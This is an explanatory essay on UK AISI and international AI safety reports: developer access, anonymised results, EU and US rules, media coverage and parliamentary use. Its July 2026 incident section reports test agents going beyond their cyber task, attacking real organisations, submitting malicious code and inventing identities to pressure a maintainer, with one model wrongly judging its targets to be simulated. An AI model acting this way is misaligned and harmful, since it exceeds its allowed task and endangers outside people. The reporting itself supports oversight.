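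For most companies' models, losing early access delays testing. Once a model is on sale, AISI can test it as any customer could, although with the model's safeguards on. Mythos 5.1 went only to approved partners, so AISI had no other way to test it. Missing a model like that can distort a trend. If it is the strongest model, a line tracking the best result so far stays flat, and progress seems to have slowed.

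The 2024 agreement between the two institutes to share model access did not prevent any of this. AISI therefore depends on the American government as well as American companies. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was confident that testing would continue.

Access can also be limited without any dispute. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's hosting of Kimi K3 prevented the British and American institutes from running some of their tests. Testers depend least on developers when a model is open-weight, since nobody can take the weights back after release.

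### What outsiders cannot see

AISI leaves model and company names out of the Trends Report, averages results across tasks, and withholds its methods for high-risk tests. It also gives findings to companies and national security officials before publishing them, if it publishes them at all. The UK government says in its factsheet that these findings help companies strengthen safeguards and decide how to release a model.

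AISI has good reasons to withhold some information. A detailed account of a biological weapons test could help someone who wanted to build one, and a company needs time to repair a flaw before attackers hear about it. Keeping test questions private also makes them less likely to end up in a model's training data.

The evidence that AISI leaves out developers' names to keep its access is weaker. AISI says it left them out to show general trends, not to compare developers. It has not said that companies asked for anonymity, and its record suggests that anonymity is not a general condition of access. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-release tests that named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In November 2025 AISI published findings on whether three named Anthropic models behaved as intended, including one it had tested before release. On 28 September 2026 it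 reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Infosecurity Magazine reported that by November AISI was again testing named OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off. At least in this case, AISI kept its access after publishing an unflattering result.

Anonymity does make the reports less useful to readers. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that AISI had published only two detailed evaluations at that time, while a larger exercise covered 22 unnamed models. In about 1.8 million attempts to break the models' safeguards or make them do something illicit, testers found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about 3.4% of attempts. A customer cannot tell whether the failures were spread evenly or came mostly from two or three products. Competitors have less reason to catch up with the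 best-defended model, and journalists cannot ask the maker of the worst one for an explanation.

Anonymity also makes the trend hard to check. If the charts named the models, outsiders could compare AISI's ranking of models with METR's or Epoch AI's, and see whether a jump in the trend line came from a new model or an unusual test. AISI could have named the models without revealing any dangerous questions.

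The United Nations panel's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 argued more broadly that assurance about AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The dispute over Mythos 5.1 two months later supported this claim. An institute that fears losing access might also soften or delay its findings, and outsiders would have difficulty detecting this. AISI's publications in 2026 suggest that it has not been especially timid, but the public can judge only from the findings it chose to release.

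### The synthesis reports' dependence

The *International AI Safety Report* is written without ever asking companies for access, so no single company can block it by refusing. If AISI cannot test a model, the report can cite work by METR, CAISI or an academic group. It still depends on developers for much of the evidence it can cite.

Some of this evidence comes from system cards, documents in which a company describes a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The company decides which tests to run, which results to include and which version of the model to describe. Report writers can doubt a result, but they cannot repeat the test with a larger computing budget or ask for the failed runs. They can mark the source as having a possible conflict of interest, as the second edition does with asterisks.

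A report that synthesizes company tests also shares their known weaknesses. On 13 November 2026 Anthropic published a paper arguing that single-prompt tests and refusal counts may not show how a model behaves in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model might refuse a direct question and then answer it after ten minutes of conversation.

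Published benchmarks depend less on developers, because an outside group can run them on any model it can buy access to. But developers know the public benchmarks and may tune a model for them, and the newest models are often available only to the company and its chosen partners. Independent testers such as METR need the developer's permission for early access to a model, as AISI does. The synthesis therefore draws on a wider range of evidence than AISI does, but with less control over its quality.

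### The July 2026 testing incident

AISI switches off a model's safeguards to test its most dangerous abilities. Companies allow this because they trust AISI to contain the model. In July 2026 the containment failed in a way AISI had not anticipated.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff were comparing an old and a new cyber range, using seven models and 122 runs. Staff had given the agents internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who spotted the code and rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it.

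The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual outgoing data on the 28th, and within about an hour of the alert they stopped the runs and isolated the machines. The agents used a route that AISI itself had opened, and none broke out of its sealed environment.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run out of 35. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would take such actions elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

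AISI blamed the agents' misbehavior on several things, including its own decisions. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty instruction led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution. Staff had not thought it necessary to tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. AISI had not changed its internet access policy as models became more capable. Faulty instructions cannot be the whole explanation, since some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

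A publicity stunt to show off the developers' new tools seems unlikely, although the law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected one. The account came from a government body that was admitting its own mistakes, and GitHub, which hosted the software project, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service.

Researchers at AISI then replayed the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less marked results in models from other companies. Kumari reported that in Anthropic's own replays, which started from one point in the original run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83%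 of the time and three other models did so 0–13% of the time. The agent was already close to attacking at that point, so the 83% doesn't measure how often the model would attack in a run started from the beginning.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, staff had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring that can step in during a run, and reviewed how they design tests. Ciaran Martin, in *Control ownership perspective*, praised AISI for making changes immediately, when governments and companies usually promise reviews. In its follow-up of 23 October, AISI (2026) added that a test environment must prevent harm no matter how the model inside it behaves.

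The incident also stopped AISI's most demanding cyber tests for about two months, during which OpenAI and Anthropic released several strong models. The new network controls may also make later scores harder to compare with earlier ones. An agent that can no longer fetch a tool from the internet might fail a task it would have solved in June, and the model would then look weaker on AISI's chart unless AISI reruns old models under the new rules. AISI is checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour and planned an outside review by METR. If the check finds that agents used unauthorised help in earlier tests, some published scores may need correcting.

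### Could governments require access?

The European Union can already require developers to give it access to their models, at least on paper. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an API or by other means, including access to the source code. It can use this power when a company's documents are not enough to show that it is following the rules, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

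Such a power would make it harder for a company to ignore a tester, but it would not have solved Britain's problem in September. The Act covers models that companies place on the European market, and Mythos 5.1 had gone only to partners in the United States. The Commission would also be looking for breaches of the law, so its evaluations might not produce regular, comparable scores. The EU's code of practice for these models calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

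Legally requiring access might also reduce the cooperation a tester now gets. Companies have let AISI switch off safeguards and attack their internal monitors, which goes further than providing a login. A company facing a possible fine would probably provide what the law requires and involve its lawyers in any further request. AISI has not asked for such powers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which AISI published on the day Narayan confirmed AISI's access, states that AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Some British politicians want stricter rules for American developers, according to NDTV Profit.

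American states have concentrated on disclosure. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish their safety plans and state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but they do not have to give any evaluators access. New York's RAISE Act, which also centres on safety plans and incident reports, takes effect in January 2027. Where a law requires an independent audit, the auditor mainly checks whether a company followed its own plan. A government could learn from such an audit that a company had skipped its own tests, but not how capable the model was or how it compared with last year's.

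In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These evaluators could see models months before release. AISI argued in October that this period matters more than it used to, because risks now appear during development, when companies are already using the models internally. A tester who receives a finished checkpoint shortly before launch would miss those risks.

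The promise is voluntary, like AISI's agreements, and it is unclear how far the two companies have carried it out. In November, Business Standard still described much safety testing as done inside the companies by their own staff. Evaluators who work in a company's offices and rely on it for information may also become reluctant to criticise it. The most important term for the public reports will be whether embedded evaluators are allowed to publish their findings without the company's approval.

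## How were the reports received and used?

Journalists, trade bodies and law firms mostly summarised the reports and seldom questioned their methods. Politicians cited them in debates, usually to support a position they already held. There is much less evidence that the reports changed any government's or company's decisions.

### The Trends Report in the government's words

The UK government promised "hard numbers" in its press release for the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, and both the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, contrasted the report's evidence with speculation. *AI Security Institute* (2025), a government factsheet issued the same day, states the aim of cutting through hype and misinformation. It also describes AISI's work with companies as "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI, which is closer to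 promotion.

The wish to reassure seems to have affected the order of the findings in the press release, which began with safeguards, claiming "huge strides", and only then turned to the rapid rise in capabilities. The release did include the main caveats, stating that testers could still get past the safeguards of every system, and that the results came from controlled tests and were neither a forecast nor an assessment of current risks.

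Leung made similar comments to reporters. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes her as saying that AI development continues to be "very, very fast", but that the improvement in safeguards is "a really positive story".

### What the coverage led with

Writers covering the same report chose very different headlines. The trade site DIGIT repeated the press release almost word for word, including its mistaken statement that an expert-level cyber task requires "up to" ten years of experience. A week later, *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* (Werner, 2025) gave nearly the opposite emphasis to the government's. AISI's data cannot show whether Werner or the government was right, because AISI measured capabilities in success rates and safeguards in hours of expert effort, and the two have no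 common scale.

Transformer, which specialises in AI policy, led with novices doing dangerous laboratory work and with self-replication. It kept AISI's caveats that models would probably fail to self-replicate in real conditions and that there was no evidence of them trying spontaneously. It was less careful with the virus study, writing that AI made novices "almost five times more likely" to produce a feasible protocol. AISI's figure was for odds, so the increase in likelihood was smaller. Transformer also wrote that AISI had tested this in a laboratory, although AISI compared the two groups' written protocols.

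The most distorted headline was eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025). The survey had asked about using AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction rather than therapy, so someone who had chatted with an assistant for company once in the past year would have counted. eWeek also described a "hidden mental health crisis", which the survey did not measure.

Professional readers made less obvious mistakes. The law firm CMS put AISI's least settled subject in the title of *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), though its first paragraph made clear that models had underperformed only when told to. CMS told clients that models were "fast catching up" with specialists in chemistry, but models had overtaken the specialists in 2024. It also wrote that AISI recommended buying AI on the basis of evaluation evidence, resistance to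 jailbreaks and good governance. The government had said that the report was not meant to make policy recommendations, so CMS may have presented general closing remarks as advice.

*UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the trade association techUK, is a careful summary with page references and no criticism. It makes one significant error, defining self-replication as models copying themselves without being told to, when AISI had set its models the task. In February 2026, techUK's *The release of the international AI safety report 2026* (2026) praised the international report as the most comprehensive global assessment of its kind. A trade body has little reason to criticise a government tester that its members may work with, so the lack of criticism is weak evidence that the industry had no objections to the methods.

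The report got a good deal of attention from people who could have questioned its findings, but little scrutiny. CMS, techUK and Transformer did not ask how many people took part in the virus study, why AISI reported only 11 of its 20 self-replication tests, or which models it had tested. How much weight readers can give the headline figures depends on the answers.

### The international report at Paris and New Delhi

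The first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, just before the AI summit in Paris, where France and the United States had other priorities. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Axios (2025). A commentary in The Straits Times argued that safety and governance had become much lower priorities. It said that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to promote French companies, but that US pressure was the main reason AI risk was left to side discussions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also felt that the summit had shifted from risk towards commercial opportunities.

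Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reported that neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's declaration at the time. Britain had commissioned the report and was still paying for its secretariat, but it did not sign what other governments agreed a few weeks after the report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

The second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the summit in New Delhi. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) said the report's findings would inform the discussions there, and Narayan welcomed it as a strong evidence base for "the right decisions". Both statements were made before the summit, so they are evidence of what the organisers hoped for, but not of whether delegates used the report.

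Australia's industry department went beyond praise and republished the two 2025 Key Updates on its own website. This put the text where Australian officials and companies already look for guidance, though republishing took little effort and doesn't show that the government acted on the updates.

### Criticism of focus, and of making no recommendations

Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) led with uncertainty, where the chair's office had led with rapid progress. It also noticed that the second edition treats discrimination and social bias only briefly, while the first went into more detail. (Computer Weekly nonetheless listed environmental damage among the threats covered, although the writers had dropped that subject.)

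The narrower focus matters to people who had used the first edition to criticise the government. A witness to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, presumably referring to that edition, complained that ministers had announced no plans to address the current risks "comprehensively set out in their own International AI Safety Report". A campaigner making the same complaint after February 2026 would find less material on discrimination or privacy to quote. The later edition covers these subjects less because the UN panel was due to address them, but the panel did not report until five months later.

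Neither edition recommends policies. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) noted this about the first edition, and Inside Privacy (2026), the law firm Covington's blog, noted it about the second. Inside Privacy expected the evidence to become a reference point for several regulatory initiatives, but did not name any. Stephen Clare, one of the lead writers, defended the approach in China Daily, saying that politicians' priority should be to understand a "potentially quite wild situation", whatever their views on policy.

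The best argument for Clare's position is that governments as different as China's and Britain's nominated people to the advisory panel, and they would probably stop if the report recommended which laws to pass. The drawback is that a minister can welcome the report without accepting or rejecting anything in it. Others can still add their own recommendations, as CMS did with the Trends Report.

AISI has since moved a little closer to giving advice. In October 2026 it set out the technical practices it thought AI developers most urgently needed. It addressed them to companies and has still not proposed legislation.

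### The American absence in 2026

The first edition listed the US Department of Commerce among its nominating governments, but the second edition's list omits the United States. Bengio confirmed that the American government had declined to put its name to the second edition, although it had commented on earlier drafts. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, so there is no official explanation.

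Ali counted 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations behind the first edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, 32 in total. The difference is consistent with a single departure, but one country could also have joined while two left.

American officials may have disliked the content, or they may have been withdrawing from international bodies in general, as the United States did from the World Health Organization that January. They commented on drafts, which suggests they had at least engaged with the text. But a general withdrawal seems more likely, because in February the same government objected to a UN panel that had not yet written anything.

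The United States' absence probably made little difference to what the report says, because panel members give only technical feedback and the leading American AI companies reviewed the draft. It matters more for how the report is received in Washington, where officials can now treat it as other countries' work even though most of the models it describes are American. Bengio responded mildly, saying that the greater the consensus around the world, the better.

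### The vote on the UN panel

At the request of the United States, the United Nations General Assembly held a recorded vote on appointing the panel and approved its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Inquirer reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members cast no recorded vote, and some of them may have been absent.

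The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything, and its terms of reference bar it from recommending policies. Her objection makes more sense as a prediction that a scientific assessment will lead to rules, as some of the panel's supporters hope.

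Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's links to Russian institutions, which included managing a leading state-owned bank.

The supporters wanted different things from the panel:

- Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, stressed fair inclusion in decisions about AI and regretted that there had been a vote at all.
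- China asked the panel to make capacity-building in poorer countries a core issue.
- Cyprus, speaking for the EU and others, called on members to protect the panel's scientific quality and independence.
- Britain asked the members to agree, and publish, how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement.

Only Britain's request dealt with method in any detail. The panel's later rule that no member has to endorse every point meets part of that request.

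When the *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, much of the coverage followed the panel's own announcement. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted both co-chairs and the secretary-general, António Guterres, and listed the seven subject areas. It included none of the panel's figures on capabilities and no outside opinion. Moon's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (2026) led with the gap between AI's progress and governments' response, and summarized the panel as saying that AI is "neither inherently good nor bad" but needs better safeguards.

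The panel is not allowed to make recommendations, but Guterres urged leaders to act together "without delay". His words are probably what most people heard, so in practice the launch came with a recommendation.

The report was first used officially a few days later, at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, to which all 193 member states were invited. Brookings describes that meeting as "informed by" the report, but delegates had about a week to read it, so it can hardly have changed their governments' positions much.

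### Citations in Parliament

The clearest record of people using the reports is in the House of Lords. On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government to seek an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He quoted the Trends Report's warning that unintended behaviour could, in the worst case, lead to an irreversible loss of control (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The warning comes from the report's explanation of why AISI studies the subject, not from its measurements.

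Lord Hunt also cited warnings from Amodei and from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support. He would surely have asked for a moratorium even without the Trends Report, but it gave him a government source for a claim that ministers might otherwise have dismissed as coming from campaigners.

Another peer, Lord Tarassenko, also drew on AISI but reached the opposite conclusion. He said that after talking to colleagues there and at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, he thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He asked instead for a consultation on regulating general-purpose AI, which would consider whether to put AISI on a statutory footing and whether to compel companies to open their models for testing.

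The House of Lords Library, which briefs peers before debates, used the report more neutrally. It quoted AISI's finding that some of the capabilities needed to evade human control were improving, and added that nobody knows how fast they will advance or whether AI systems would use them.

Ministers have tended to cite AISI's existence more than its figures. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in June 2026 a minister told peers that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. Less than three months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access.

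### Did the reports change any decisions?

Lord Tarassenko's proposal for a commission is a useful test of the reports' influence because the dates are known. On 3 February 2026, the day the second *International AI Safety Report* came out, he told the Lords that its key finding was that AI had progressed faster than anticipated. He then asked whether it was time for AISI and the Alan Turing Institute to convene an expert group on the subject (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Taken alone, his question looks like a direct effect of the report.

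But he had backed a commission five days earlier, in the moratorium debate, after Baroness Harding proposed one, so the report at most changed the commission's subject from the ethics of superintelligent AI to the speed of progress towards it. The minister, Lord Leong, did not agree to set one up, and the government would almost certainly have decided the same without the report.

The UK government's claim that it would use the Trends Report to inform policy decisions, made in its factsheet, is harder to test. The same factsheet described the existing policy of leaving AI to each sector's regulators. Lord Leong repeated this position in February, saying the government would "legislate where necessary". When a peer then asked whether Britain might copy California's disclosure rules for developers, Leong responded by describing plans for skills training and support for British companies.

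Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that in July 2026 a minister answered a question about AI legislation by citing a bill on regulation for growth and AISI's work. In a June debate that Westminster Brief reproduced, the opening speaker, a peer, had criticised this "wait and see" approach and called for an AI bill covering all sectors.

*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that by September the government was considering narrower measures on national security risks, though it would not support a private member's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. AISI concentrates on these risks, so this is the most plausible case of it influencing policy. That influence may not have come through a public report, however. AISI is part of a ministry and briefs officials directly, and by September ministers also had to consider the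 attack on Hugging Face and AISI's own testing incident.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has plausibly strengthened companies' safeguards by showing them the flaws it finds. But it had been giving companies its results for two years before it published the Trends Report, so the report itself cannot have caused the improvement in safeguards that it describes. Publication added an audience of peers, journalists and lawyers who had no access to the private results.

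Arguably, the reports only need to inform people. In a March 2026 written answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan described AISI's role as deepening understanding and giving Britain the best available evidence for an uncertain future. On this view, the lack of an AI bill does not count against the reports, because Parliament and ministers decide what to do with the evidence. However, Rishi Sunak's government promised in 2023 that the findings would inform eventual rules, and three years later there was no AI bill. But fewer people would probably trust AISI's measurements if it also campaigned for a particular law.

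If the reports are meant to inform, one would expect ministers to describe the evidence accurately, but their record is mixed. In January 2026 the minister Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that AISI had reported a sharp rise in capabilities, "with continued growth almost certain" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). AISI had written that the trends were not guaranteed to continue. A week later Lord Leong said that AISI had carried out more than 30 tests "in the last couple of months", against "clear red lines". The Trends Report covers more than 30 models tested over two years, and AISI's tests have no pass mark. He may have been referring to unpublished tests, but it seems more likely that he misremembered the headline.
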